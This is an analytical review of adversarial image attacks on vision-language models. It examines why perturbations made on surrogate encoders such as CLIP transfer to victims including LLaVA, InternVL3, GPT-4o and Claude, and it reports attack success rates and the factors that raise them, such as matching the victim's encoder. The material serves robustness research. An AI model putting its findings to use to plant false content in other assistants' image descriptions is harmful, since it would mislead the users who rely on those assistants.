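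If *c* is the error rate on unaltered images and *a* is the error rate after the attack, then (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) is the net share of correct answers that the attack made wrong. The last column below applies this formula to the reported figures for the grounding-driven attack.

| Victim model | Errors, unaltered images | Errors, attacked images | Net share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
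| LLaVA | 51.2% | 64.2% | 27% |
| BLIP-2 | 88.8% | 93.6% | 43% |
| OpenFlamingo | 90.0% | 98.2% | 82% |
| Kimi-VL | 8.0% | 56.2% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 43.0% | 29% |

BLIP-2 failed almost nine times in ten on unaltered images, which makes it appear far more vulnerable than Kimi-VL in the uncorrected scores. Correcting for these failures changes the ranking.

Even this correction may be too small. All eight attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried on Kimi-VL, weak and strong, produced error rates between 51.0% and 56.2%. Such a narrow range suggests a common cause. Preparing the images for the surrogate may have reduced their resolution and blurred the small print that the questions were about. A control with random noise, processed in the same way, would show whether this is the cause.

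Zhang and colleagues don't report what success rate the judge would give for captions if an attack had no effect, but their weakest attack hints at it. On LLaVA, the captions stayed as similar to the original images as they were before the attack, by an automatic measure, yet the judge counted 17.6% of them as successes.

Untargeted scores based on a similarity threshold have the same weakness. Two attacks that Li and colleagues tested on Claude 3.5 almost never produced the target, with targeted success of 0.4% and 0.1%, yet their untargeted success was 42.2% and 36.1%. On GPT-5, the same two attacks had untargeted success of 7.6% and 5.1%. Claude 3.5 may have been easier to disturb, or its descriptions of a picture may have varied so much between requests that they often fell below the threshold without an attack. Asking it to describe each unaltered picture twice would have distinguished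 the two explanations.

This problem affects targeted success much less, because a model rarely describes a harbour as a bowl of fruit by accident. In the same experiments, the weakest attacks reached at most 0.8% targeted success on any of the four commercial models, so the rate of accidental success is probably below 1%.

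## What theory predicts about transfer with and without a shared encoder

For an attack to transfer, Zhang and colleagues require that it change both the encoder's output (the encoder condition) and the model's answer (the text condition). An attack that changes a shared encoder's output meets the first condition on every model that uses that encoder, but it may still leave a model's answer unchanged.

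Suppose the victim's encoder has the surrogate's exact weights and prepares images in the same way. Both networks then compute the same function of the same input, so their outputs are equal:

*f*(victim)(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(surrogate)(*x* + *δ*)

When the surrogate and the victim share an image encoder, an adversarial image changes the encoder's output vectors by the same amount in both models. Whether the victim's answer changes still depends on its projector and language model.

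### A new projector, then a new encoder

The three-pixel toy encoder was *f*(*x*) = (*x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₂ + 2*x*₃). The attack changed the pixels from (10, 4, 3) to (12, 2, 1), which moved the embedding from (6, 10) to (10, 4), close to the target of (12, 2).

Suppose an assistant uses this encoder with a projector that passes one number to the language model, the first output minus the second. The attack raises this number from −4 to 6, and the target would give 10. If the language model answers "harbour" to negative numbers and "fruit" to positive ones, the attack succeeds. Another developer uses the same frozen encoder with a projector that adds three times the first output to twice the second. The attack still changes the encoder's outputs exactly as the attacker predicted, but the changes cancel in this sum. It is 38 both before and after the attack, so the answer can't change.

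Such complete cancellation requires a projector that discards information, as this one does by reducing two numbers to one. Developers train real projectors on the encoder's vectors for ordinary photographs, so two projectors trained on the same frozen encoder should both lead the language model from a bowl's vectors to the word "bowl". A targeted attack that brings the vectors of a harbour photograph close to those of a real bowl should therefore work with either projector. An untargeted attack may push the vectors into a region that no photograph occupies, where the projectors may respond differently because training has not constrained them there.

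An unrelated encoder can fail the encoder condition outright. For example, *g*(*x*) = (*x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₂ − *x*₃) outputs (14, 1) for both the original and the altered pixels. But separate training might also produce an encoder that computes (*x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₂ + 2*x*₃), whose second output is the same as the surrogate's. The attack moves this encoder's output from (14, 10) to (14, 4), although it shares no weights with the surrogate.

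The patch comparison by Zhang and colleagues also included pairs of separately trained encoders. SigLIP's most important patches overlapped with those of CLIP ViT-L/14 by about 27% and with those of CLIP ViT-B/16 by about 17%, where chance would give 20%. These figures are weak evidence about attacks, because the overlap between CLIP ViT-L/14 and LLaVA-1.5 was no higher than chance, even though their encoders must respond to pixel changes in nearly the same way.

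### Three explanations and their predictions

An adversarial image made using CLIP may fool a victim model because the victim contains CLIP or an encoder derived from it. The victim may instead have a separately trained encoder that learned some of the same features as CLIP, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Or the attack may have added real traces of the target to the image, such as the curve of a bowl, which any good vision system would detect.

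| Explanation | Expected success on a separately trained encoder | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder reuse | Close to the floor rate | High success on encoders with no common ancestor |
| Features learned in common | Falls as training data and methods diverge | A collapse between siblings trained in the same way |
| Real traces of the target | High on any capable vision system | Other networks cannot recognize the pattern on its own |

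A single attack can succeed for several reasons. Real traces of the target can explain success only in targeted attacks, since an untargeted attack has no target. This explanation is also more plausible at a perturbation budget of 16/255 than at 2/255, which leaves little room for shapes or textures.

### Features that classifiers learn in common

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the best-known account of shared features. They studied image classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list. With two labels, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature *u* is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

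E[ *y* · *u*(*x*) ] > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to every image:

E[ min over *δ* of *y* · *u*(*x* + *δ*) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures should therefore learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses one of these features in one classifier should reverse it in the other.

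To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to another class. They then relabelled the images with those classes, which looked wrong to a person, and trained a new classifier on them. When the new labels were random, the new classifier still labelled 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, all images from a class got the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned from the visible content would mislabel ordinary test images. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in unaltered photographs.

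They connected this to transfer by training five architectures on a relabelled set made with a single ResNet-50 classifier. The architectures that learned most from the set were also the ones the ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled most often. Five architectures is a small sample, but a result from Preetum Nakkiran supports the same connection. He constructed perturbations that do not transfer and found that they could not teach a classifier to perform well. His result also shows that some adversarial images exploit only the quirks of one network.

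All of these classifiers learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are also useful under other training methods. They extracted the features from a supervised classifier and used them to train encoders in three other ways: matching two views of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then divided each encoder's accuracy by that of an encoder trained the same way on normal images. On CIFAR-10, this ratio fell as low as 0.31 for non-robust features but never below 0.79 for robust ones. Adversarial images transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even when both networks were ResNet-50s.

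If this holds for large encoders, the training method affects transfer more than the architecture does. Adversarial images made on CLIP should transfer fairly well to other CLIP models, perhaps to SigLIP, and much less to DINOv2, which learned without captions. However, the experiments used small images and included no encoder trained on image–text pairs, so they can't show whether CLIP's loss and SigLIP's are close enough to count as one method.

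### Do capable encoders converge?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as models become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if their architectures, training data and input types differ. If this is right, attackers would have less need for a shared encoder as models improve.

The evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the pattern of similarities among a set of images in two networks. Another measure counts how many of each image's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size and searching for the best-matching layers inflate such scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with those obtained after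 shuffling the images. The upward trend in CKA then largely disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours remained.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, then separated which images are related from how far apart they are. They connected all the images in each network by the shortest possible set of links, and counted the links that two networks had in common. This agreement also grew with model capacity, so convergence extends beyond close neighbours. They next gave each shared link a weight that falls when the networks disagree about its length:

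weight = exp( −|log *D*₁ − log *D*₂| / τ )

Here *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the rescaled distances in the two networks, and a smaller τ is stricter. At τ = 1, a link twice as long in one network as in the other gets a weight of 0.5. At τ = 0.01, a difference of 1% reduces the weight to about 0.37. As You and colleagues made the test stricter, agreement fell and its trend with capacity flattened. Capable models increasingly match in placing two harbours closer to each other than to a bowl, but they match much less in how much closer.

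Studies also differ on how much similarity comes from learning. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports 30 to 100 times more alignment between trained vision encoders than between untrained ones. In language models, however, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found higher CKA scores for untrained networks (0.864) than for trained ones (0.612). A CKA score therefore means little without an untrained baseline for the same kind of model.

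A larger problem is that these measures use ordinary images, whereas transfer depends on how encoders respond to changes that no camera would produce. Suppose that in every ordinary three-pixel picture the first pixel is twice the second plus 2, as in (10, 4, 3). An encoder that computes (*x*₂ + 2, *x*₂ + 2*x*₃) then gives exactly the same embeddings as *f* on all ordinary pictures, so the two would score as perfectly similar on any measure. The attacked picture (12, 2, 1) breaks the pattern, and *f* gives (10, 4) while the other encoder gives (4, 4). The attacker wanted to raise the first output from 6 to 12, but the attack lowered the other encoder's first output to 4. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. The training methods they compared all yield good features for ordinary images, yet their adversarial images transfer poorly.

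*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used CKA to design an attack. It compared the last five layers of two CLIP surrogates with those of the encoders in LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5, using 1,000 captioned photographs. The most similar layers were not always the final ones, so the attack aligns the image with its target at several late layers. In one comparison, adding those layers raised average success on six commercial models from 59.8% to 71.2%, which fits the idea of shared features. The similarity scores are harder to interpret, because earlier LLaVA models contain CLIP and the smaller InternVL3 models contain a descendant of it. If the newer versions keep these encoders, the similarity may come from that shared origin.

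### Traces of the target in the perturbation

One way to look for real traces of the target class in a perturbation is to test it without the photograph. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) did this with classifiers, magnifying perturbations and giving them to several networks as images. The networks assigned perturbations from the paper's own attack to the target class more often than those from an earlier attack, TTP. The surrogate, VGG-19, assigned 75% of the TTP perturbations to the target class, but DenseNet-121 assigned only 9% and ResNet-50 only 11%. The TTP perturbations therefore contained something that other networks recognized, but most of their effect depended on the surrogate.

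For multimodal models the evidence is less direct. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced M-Attack, examined images from earlier attacks that had failed to transfer. Their perturbations were spread almost uniformly and had little structure. Among AnyAttack's failures, GPT-4o gave vague descriptions in 13% of cases and Gemini 2.0 in 76%. The paper concludes that a successful image needs fine local detail as well as the target's general meaning. That supports the idea of real traces, but structured noise could also exploit features that only networks detect.

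The distinction between robust and non-robust features may not be sharp. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that both rely on the same underlying patterns. If so, noise that looks meaningless could be a weak or distorted copy of real content. The practical question would be how much of that content a person or a differently trained network could still recognize.

### Rotated representations

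Networks can also behave identically while storing information differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, used this fact to explain why some attacks transfer and others do not. Their model network turns an input *x* into *H* internal numbers, φ(*x*), and multiplies them by weights *w* to get an output, *w* · φ(*x*). A second network stores the same information after a rotation *Q* and has weights that compensate:

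φ̃(*x*) = *Q*⁻¹ φ(*x*),  *w̃* = *Q*ᵀ *w*

The rotation cancels, so *w̃* · φ̃(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*) for every input. Any change to the input, adversarial or not, has the same effect on both networks.

The result is very different if the attacker adds a vector *d* directly to the internal numbers. The first network's output changes by *w* · *d* and the second's by *w* · (*Qd*). For a given length, the most damaging *d* points along *w*. The transfer ratio, which is the second network's change divided by the first's, is then

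*R* = *w* · (*Qw*) / ‖*w*‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between *w* and its rotated copy. If the rotation is random, the rotated copy points in a random direction and *R* is one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the *H* coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so the average of *R*² is 1/*H*. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is zero and the variance is 1/*H*. The average size of *R* is about √(2/(π*H*)).

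For *H* = 1,024, the length of CLIP ViT-L/14's patch vectors, the average |*R*| is about 0.025, so an internal change typically keeps about a fortieth of its effect, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way. Gupta and colleagues bound the chance that |*R*| reaches *t* by 2 exp(−(*H* − 1)*t*²/2). The chance that |*R*| reaches 0.1, a tenth of the original effect, is therefore at most 1.2%, and the chance that it reaches 0.2 is at most about three in a billion.

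For example, a second assistant could store the embedding (*z*₁, *z*₂) as (*z*₂, −*z*₁) and output minus the sum of the two stored numbers. It would give the same outputs as the toy assistant with the first projector, −4 for the original picture and 6 for the altered one. But adding the embedding's change, (4, −6), directly to the stored numbers raises the toy assistant's output by 10 and the second assistant's by only 2.

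Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. Pixel perturbations transferred, but perturbations of internal layers mostly did not, with a partial exception at the first layer, where the networks may have diverged least. They also made 13 versions of one Llama language model by fine-tuning it for up to 800 steps. Internal attacks often transferred between these versions, whose vectors for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. An encoder that has had only a little further training may likewise produce vectors close to its parent's, but InternViT-300M has had far more training than that.

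The theorem also limits what similarity scores can show. Rotation doesn't change linear CKA, the usual form, so the two networks in the theorem would score a perfect 1 even though internal changes almost never transfer between them. Plots of raw vectors can instead make equivalent encoders look different, because two encoders that compute the same thing in rotated coordinates could form separate clusters. This could be true of the clusters that Mei and colleagues found in patch vectors from the encoders of LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL. They suggested that heavy adaptation explains why images made on the latter two transfer poorly.

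### Is an image an input or an internal change?

Gupta and colleagues extend their argument to multimodal models by treating text as the language model's data and an image as a disturbance of its internal activity. They use this distinction to explain why images meant to control a model's behaviour often fail on other models.

The theorem does not quite support that step, because it considers the same fixed vector being added inside both networks. An attacker who submits an image cannot add such a vector, since the victim's own encoder and projector process the image and express the result in the victim's own coordinates. The pixels are an input to the whole system, so if two assistants computed the same function of pixels and text, an altered image would transfer perfectly between them, however different their internal vectors were.

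Failures to transfer must therefore come from assistants computing different functions of the altered image. The analogy with internal changes is still useful for attacks that control behaviour. Such an image may work by sending the language model vectors that no photograph would produce, and a different projector will turn the same pixels into different vectors. An image that makes a harbour look like a bowl can instead rely on every capable assistant having learned to say "bowl" when its own vectors represent one. False content should therefore transfer more easily than control over behaviour. When assistants reuse the same encoder, its output also has the same coordinates in each of them, so the projector is the first place their coordinates can differ.

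*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) provides evidence against treating adversarial images purely as changes inside a model. It optimized images on MiniGPT-4, an open multimodal model, to give answers a chosen sentiment. The success rate for positive sentiment rose from 13% without an attack to 47% on a LLaVA model with a different language model, but fell from 28% to 23% on GPT-4o. Each image was the best of ten versions, which may inflate the gains, but an internal change should rarely achieve even that much on LLaVA if the two models use unrelated coordinates. Gupta and colleagues note that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and that they studied only models with a separate encoder and projector.

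### An alignment theorem that assumes agreement

Jia and colleagues' theorem on the advantage of optimal transport over uniform matching is closer to the attacks used on commercial systems. It uses only gradients with respect to pixels, so rotating the victim's internal vectors would make no difference.

The proof needs two assumptions. On the surrogate, each wrong pair of clusters must cost at least Δ more than the right one. On the victim, the gradient must agree with the surrogate's gradient for right pairs and not for wrong ones. In symbols, their inner product is *A* for a right pair and −*B* for a wrong pair, with *A* > 0, *B* ≥ 0 and an error of at most ξ. The transport-guided step is then better for the victim, provided it is small enough and

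*s* · log *K* / Δ + 2ξ / (*A* + *B*) < 1 − 1/*K*

where *K* is the number of clusters and *s* controls how sharply the method prefers cheap pairs. Jia and colleagues use *K* = 10 and *s* = 0.1. Even with no error on the victim, Δ must then exceed about 0.26, on a scale where a perfect match costs 0 and perpendicular vectors cost 1. The theorem also covers an ordinary gradient step with strict matching, while the full attack relaxes the matching and uses only the gradient's signs.

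An attacker can check Δ on the surrogate, but *A*, *B* and ξ depend on the victim. If *A* is positive, a pixel change that improves a correct match on the surrogate also moves the victim towards the target, which is already transfer on a small scale. This agreement could come from encoder reuse, from features both models learned, or from real traces of the target. The theorem shows how an attack can make better use of the agreement, but not why the models agree.

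## Experiments that match or mismatch the attacked encoder and the victim's encoder

An experimenter can measure how similarly two models respond to the same altered pixels by keeping the victim model fixed and making the images on different surrogates, or by keeping the surrogate fixed and changing the victim. Many early studies did neither, and attacked a model through its own encoder or a closely related one. Zhang and colleagues place InstructTA and a 2024 study by Xuanming Cui and colleagues in this group, then run both kinds of comparison themselves.

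### One victim, four surrogates

Zhang and colleagues altered photographs from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned pictures, using four surrogates and four untargeted attacks, and asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe the results. The attacks were VT-Attack; the grounding-driven attack; the attack by Cui and colleagues, which moves an image's embedding away from its caption's; and Attack-Bard, which moves it away from the original image's. The table gives the percentage of altered images whose descriptions, according to a judge model, no longer fitted the original photograph.

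| Surrogate | Cui and colleagues | Attack-Bard | VT-Attack | Grounding-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 41.8% | 38.4% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 28.4% | 21.0% | 28.4% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 19.8% | 24.6% | 28.4% | 34.2% |
| DINOv2, base size | 16.0% | 16.4% | 19.2% | 19.6% |

Every attack works best from CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder closest to LLaVA's own, and worst from DINOv2, which learned without captions. For the grounding-driven attack, the success rate splits into three parts:

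55.4 = 19.6 + 17.0 + 18.8

Images made on DINOv2 succeed 19.6% of the time. Using a separately trained CLIP instead adds 17.0 points, and using the matched encoder adds another 18.8, which brings the total to 55.4%. Replacing the matched encoder with the separately trained CLIP therefore lowers total success by about a third (18.8/55.4 = 34%), or the success above the DINOv2 rate by about half (18.8/35.8 = 53%).

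The second fraction uses the DINOv2 rate as the floor, but nobody measured the floor for these captions. It is probably no higher than 16.0%, the lowest rate in the table, because altering an image should not improve its caption. The matched encoder would account for 34% of the attack's real success if the floor were zero, and 48% if it were 16.0%.

The similarity between LLaVA's captions and the original photographs suggests that a larger share of the effect, about three quarters, disappears without the matched encoder. Zhang and colleagues measured this similarity with five CLIP models, and it averaged 0.3151 for unaltered images. The grounding-driven attack lowered the average by 0.0180 when run on the matched encoder, but by only 0.0047 on CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.0035 on SigLIP. When the attack was run on DINOv2, the average rose by 0.0010.

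The two measures differ partly because the similarity score uses LLaVA's captions for unaltered images as its baseline, which cancels out LLaVA's ordinary mistakes. The score also reflects how wrong a caption is, while the judge only answers yes or no. The score's scale is hard to interpret, so the exact fraction matters less than the DINOv2 result. Images made on DINOv2 seem to have almost no effect on LLaVA, so most of their 19.6% probably comes from mistakes LLaVA would make without an attack.

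CLIP ViT-B/16 and SigLIP do about equally well as surrogates. Their rates for the grounding-driven attack differ by 2.4 points, and with 1,000 images each rate is uncertain by about three points. SigLIP does better with Attack-Bard. CLIP ViT-B/16 therefore gained no clear advantage from sharing a developer and training data with LLaVA's encoder, but training without captions made DINOv2 a much worse surrogate. This fits the theory that encoders trained by the same method learn some of the same fragile features.

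One row of results is doubtful. For CLIP ViT-B/16, all seven reported figures are identical for VT-Attack and the attack by Cui and colleagues, probably because of a copying error. The main pattern doesn't depend on that row, since VT-Attack also scores 28.4% from SigLIP.

A more serious problem is that the surrogates differ in size as well as identity. CLIP ViT-L/14 is a large model, while CLIP ViT-B/16 and the DINOv2 model are the smaller base size. A larger encoder may be a better surrogate for any victim, in which case some of the 18.8 points come from size rather than matching. Another ViT-L/14, trained from a different random start, would control for this. A second test would be to attack a model with an unrelated encoder. If images made on CLIP ViT-B/16 also did worse there than images made on CLIP ViT-L/14, size would be part of the explanation.

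DINOv2 also has no text encoder, so an attack that compares an image with a caption has to drop that comparison or borrow a text encoder from elsewhere. This could partly explain the weaker results from DINOv2. However, Attack-Bard compares only images with images, and its success rate falls just as clearly, from 38.4% to 16.4%.

### One surrogate, six victims

Zhang and colleagues also tested images made using CLIP ViT-L/14 against five other open models. The last column of the table below is for a different task, sorting small pictures from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The models misclassify some unaltered pictures too, from 7.2% for LLaVA to 54.0% for OpenFlamingo, so the column gives the net share of correct answers lost, using the same correction as for the questions about text in images.

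| Victim model | Encoder's relation to the surrogate | Captions judged wrong | Correct classifications lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | Identical weights | 99.8% | 99% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Descended, very close | 55.4% | 63% |
| InternVL3-8B | Descended, distant | 41.2% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Unplaced | 39.0% | 46% |
| BLIP-2 | Same method | 38.6% | 78% |
| Kimi-VL | Unplaced | 33.2% | 48% |

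The attacks generally caused more wrong captions when the victim's encoder was more closely related to the attacked one. OpenFlamingo, the only exact match, gave wrong captions 99.8% of the time. But it is also a weak model that is easily disrupted. The least effective attack made its captions wrong 53.4% of the time, compared with 13% to 19% for the other five victims. Even images made on BLIP-2, whose encoder shares no weights with OpenFlamingo's, succeeded 59.4% of the time. OpenFlamingo's weakness explains only part of the result, because the matched attack succeeded far more often than these two. The similarity between OpenFlamingo's captions and the photographs also fell by 0.129, seven times as much as LLaVA's.

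The images made on BLIP-2 come from an end-to-end attack, adapted from a method by Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein, that used the complete model as its surrogate. They succeeded on 84.4% of BLIP-2's captions, 28.4% of LLaVA's, and 23% to 27% of those from InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL. BLIP-2 is therefore not unusually resistant, and the 38.6% success rate of CLIP images against it reflects the mismatch between the encoders. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the BLIP-2 attack used the language model as well as the encoder.

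The classification results fit the matching explanation less well. BLIP-2 lost more of its correct answers than LLaVA did, even though LLaVA's encoder is much closer to the surrogate, and InternVL3 lost almost as many. A separately trained encoder can evidently be just as vulnerable on some tasks. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and blurry, which may leave a model little other information to use when an attack adds misleading detail.

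Better attack design also helps against mismatched victims. Using only the part of the loss that moves an image away from its original embedding, the attack succeeded on 39.0% of LLaVA's captions, 25.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's and 23.5% of InternVL3's. The full attack reached 55.4%, 39.0% and 41.2%. Each model's success rate rose by 14 to 18 points, which was a larger proportional increase for the mismatched models. Some of the gain came from letting a few pixels change by more than the nominal budget, but this applied to every victim.

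### LLaVA with an exactly matched encoder

LLaVA's 55.4% seems low next to OpenFlamingo's 99.8% if both models contain the attacked encoder. The likely reason is that the surrogate was the 224-pixel version of CLIP, while LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version, which has different weights and a different grid of patches.

Mei and colleagues matched the encoders more closely by testing LLaVA-1.5 with the same CLIP encoder that they attacked. Their formulas count 256 patches per image, as in the 224-pixel version. On Flickr30k, VT-Attack with a budget of 4/255 cut the average caption score from 77.5 to 12.3, a fall of 84%. Zhang and colleagues used the same attack on Flickr30k at twice the budget, but found that only 46.0% of captions were wrong. The average score in Mei and colleagues' test could hardly have fallen by 84% if more than half of the captions were still acceptable. Mei and colleagues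 ran the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 100, which may explain part of the difference, but the closer match probably matters more.

The surrogate swap on LLaVA probably underestimates the advantage of having the victim's exact encoder, because it compares a near match with a mismatch. An attacker who also knew the right resolution would probably do better.

Mei and colleagues also tested two models with other encoders. They describe mPLUG-Owl2's encoder only as the model's own, so it is unclear what it was derived from. They describe the encoder of Qwen-VL, an older Alibaba model, as a very large CLIP. The table shows caption scores on COCO, another set of captioned photographs. Lower scores mean a more damaging attack.

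| Images made on | LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 115.5 | 79.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2's encoder | 114.5 | 84.5 | 9.1 | 131.8 |
| Qwen-VL's encoder | 119.4 | 86.0 | 128.3 | 19.3 |

Adversarial images ruined a model's captions when they were made on the encoder it uses, but barely affected them otherwise. Images made on CLIP lowered mPLUG-Owl2's score by about 6% and Qwen-VL's by about 5%, while images made on the models' own encoders lowered them by 93% and 86%. The budget was 8/255 for the CLIP images tested on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo and 16/255 in all other tests, so the mismatched attacks failed with twice the budget of those CLIP tests. Some scores rose slightly, probably because the tests used different samples of images.

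This is the strongest evidence that the encoder's identity matters. Each of the three surrogates works well on its own model, so weak surrogates or robust victims cannot explain the worse results on mismatched pairs. VT-Attack showed the same pattern with the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL.

The results still don't show that mismatched attacks always fail. The attacks used one surrogate and none of the crops or ensembles that help an image transfer. MiniGPT-4, which uses an EVA-CLIP encoder, was also an exception. Images made on CLIP at 16/255 reduced its score from 96.7 to 55.2. An attack on its own encoder at 8/255 reduced the score from 94.0 to 10.0 in the paper's table, or 13.7 in its text. About half of the drop therefore carried over to an encoder with different weights, though at twice the perturbation budget. Mei and colleagues also got stronger transfer to mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL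 when they used a robust encoder as the surrogate.

### Testing encoders without a language model

Every result so far depends on two steps, from the pixels to the encoder's output and from that output to the text. Image–text retrieval tests the first step more directly. A program compares the embedding of a photograph with those of many captions and picks the closest caption. The attack succeeds if the program no longer picks the right one.

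Mei and colleagues made attack images on a CLIP vision transformer and tested them on that same encoder, on CLIP-CNN, and on ALBEF, a separately developed image–text model. CLIP-CNN is a version of CLIP built as a convolutional network, which processes images through layers of small filters. They compared their attack with DRA, a method designed for transfer between models.

| Victim | Mei and colleagues' attack | DRA |
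|---|---|---|
| Same encoder | 99.9% | 100% |
| CLIP-CNN | 44.1% | 64.9% |
| ALBEF | 16.6% | 27.8% |

The attack succeeds less often as the victim's encoder becomes less related to the surrogate, as the theory of shared features predicts. CLIP-CNN has a very different architecture from the surrogate but was trained by the same method, and it was more than twice as vulnerable as ALBEF. This supports the earlier finding from small classifiers that training affects transfer more than architecture does. The figures include any retrieval errors on unaltered pictures, and only one model represents each degree of relatedness. Still, they show that much of the loss in attack success occurs before a language model is involved.

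### Attention overlap

If encoders relied on different parts of a picture, an attack on one could miss the parts that matter to another. Zhang and colleagues compared the most important fifth of patches across models. They also calculated how well the models' full rankings of the patches agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

SigLIP's ranking correlated poorly with those of CLIP ViT-L/14 (0.16) and CLIP ViT-B/16 (−0.07). LLaVA's ranking also correlated poorly with them (0.03 and 0.02, respectively).

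Zhang and colleagues use this to explain poor transfer, but their own attack results count against that explanation. LLaVA's attention agrees no better with the encoder nearly identical to its own than with the smaller CLIP, yet attacks made on the nearly identical encoder succeed much more often. The LLaVA map shows which patches the language model uses while it generates text, so it can differ from the encoder's map even when the encoder is the same.

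A more relevant check is whether an attack changes what a second encoder represents. In two illustrated examples, older attacks made on CLIP ViT-L/14 shifted the image regions that this encoder linked to the caption. Most of that shift disappeared in CLIP ViT-B/16, where the main object, such as the dog, remained the focus. The grounding-driven attack moved the focus in both encoders. Two examples can't establish a general rule, but they are consistent with this attack's higher success on victims that use a different encoder from the one attacked.

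### Choosing the false content

Knowing the victim's encoder helps much less when the attacker wants the model to report something specific. Wang and colleagues tested this on six models with a perturbation budget of 8/255. One attack, proposed by Yunqing Zhao and colleagues in 2023, moves an image's embedding towards that of the target text. Wang and colleagues always ran it on the victim's own encoder and compared it with InstructTA, which adds a generated target image and a projector that responds to instructions. A GPT-4 judge decided whether each answer described the same things as the target text.

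| Victim model | Encoder | Unaltered images | Text-matching attack | InstructTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | 0.1% | 40.1% | 51.9% |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | 0.1% | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | 0.2% | 12.1% | 16.4% |
| CogVLM | EVA2-CLIP-E | 0.4% | 7.1% | 10.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 0% | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Otter | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

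The study reports a floor, so we can be confident that almost all of these successes come from the attacks. Success rates still vary enormously, even though the text-matching attack always targets the encoder the victim uses. Fewer than one image in 50 works on Otter, although an untargeted attack on the same encoder makes OpenFlamingo fail almost every time. Knowing the encoder therefore makes it easy to spoil a model's description of an image, but doesn't necessarily make it easy to choose what the model says instead.

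BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 have the same encoder, yet the attack success rates on them differ threefold. InstructTA increased the average similarity between answer and target text by 0.29 for BLIP-2, 0.35 for InstructBLIP and 0.30 for MiniGPT-4, so the false content seems to have reached all three models about equally. Much of the difference in success rates may come from the form of the answers, since a longer or more detailed answer is more likely to include something that the judge marks as wrong.

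The attack itself had less effect on LLaVA and Otter. The text-matching version raised their similarity scores by only 0.05 and 0.07, compared with 0.26 for BLIP-2. One cause may be that this version optimizes the vector that summarizes the whole image, whereas their language models depend on patch vectors. That can't be the only cause, because BLIP-2's Q-Former also uses patch vectors.

InstructTA is only partly matched on the last three models in the table, because its text-matching part uses the victim's encoder but its image-matching part uses EVA-CLIP. It still succeeds more often than text matching alone, with 41 successes in 1,000 on LLaVA compared with 18. Adding a mismatched encoder can strengthen an attack that already uses the victim's, perhaps because it makes the changes look more like real content.

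A larger perturbation budget does not remove the limit either. On BLIP-2, InstructTA's success rate rose from 12.7% at 2/255 to 51.9% at 8/255 and 60.5% at 16/255, but was still only 60.4% at 64/255, where the changes are plainly visible. A budget that large should let an attacker move the embedding very close to the target, so the remaining failures probably have another cause.

Some failures begin with the target image. In one LLaVA example, the target text described two giraffes, a man and a woman, but the image generator drew three giraffes and one man. LLaVA then mentioned giraffes but not the two people. A better match between encoders would not fix this, because the attack had moved the image towards the wrong target.

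### InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL at two sizes

Comparing models within a family reduces some of the differences between victims. Jia and colleagues tested targeted attacks on a smaller and a larger model from each of two families, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL. They built the attacks with five surrogates: three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and the encoder of InternVL3-1B. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and the same 1,000 pairs of source and target images for every model.

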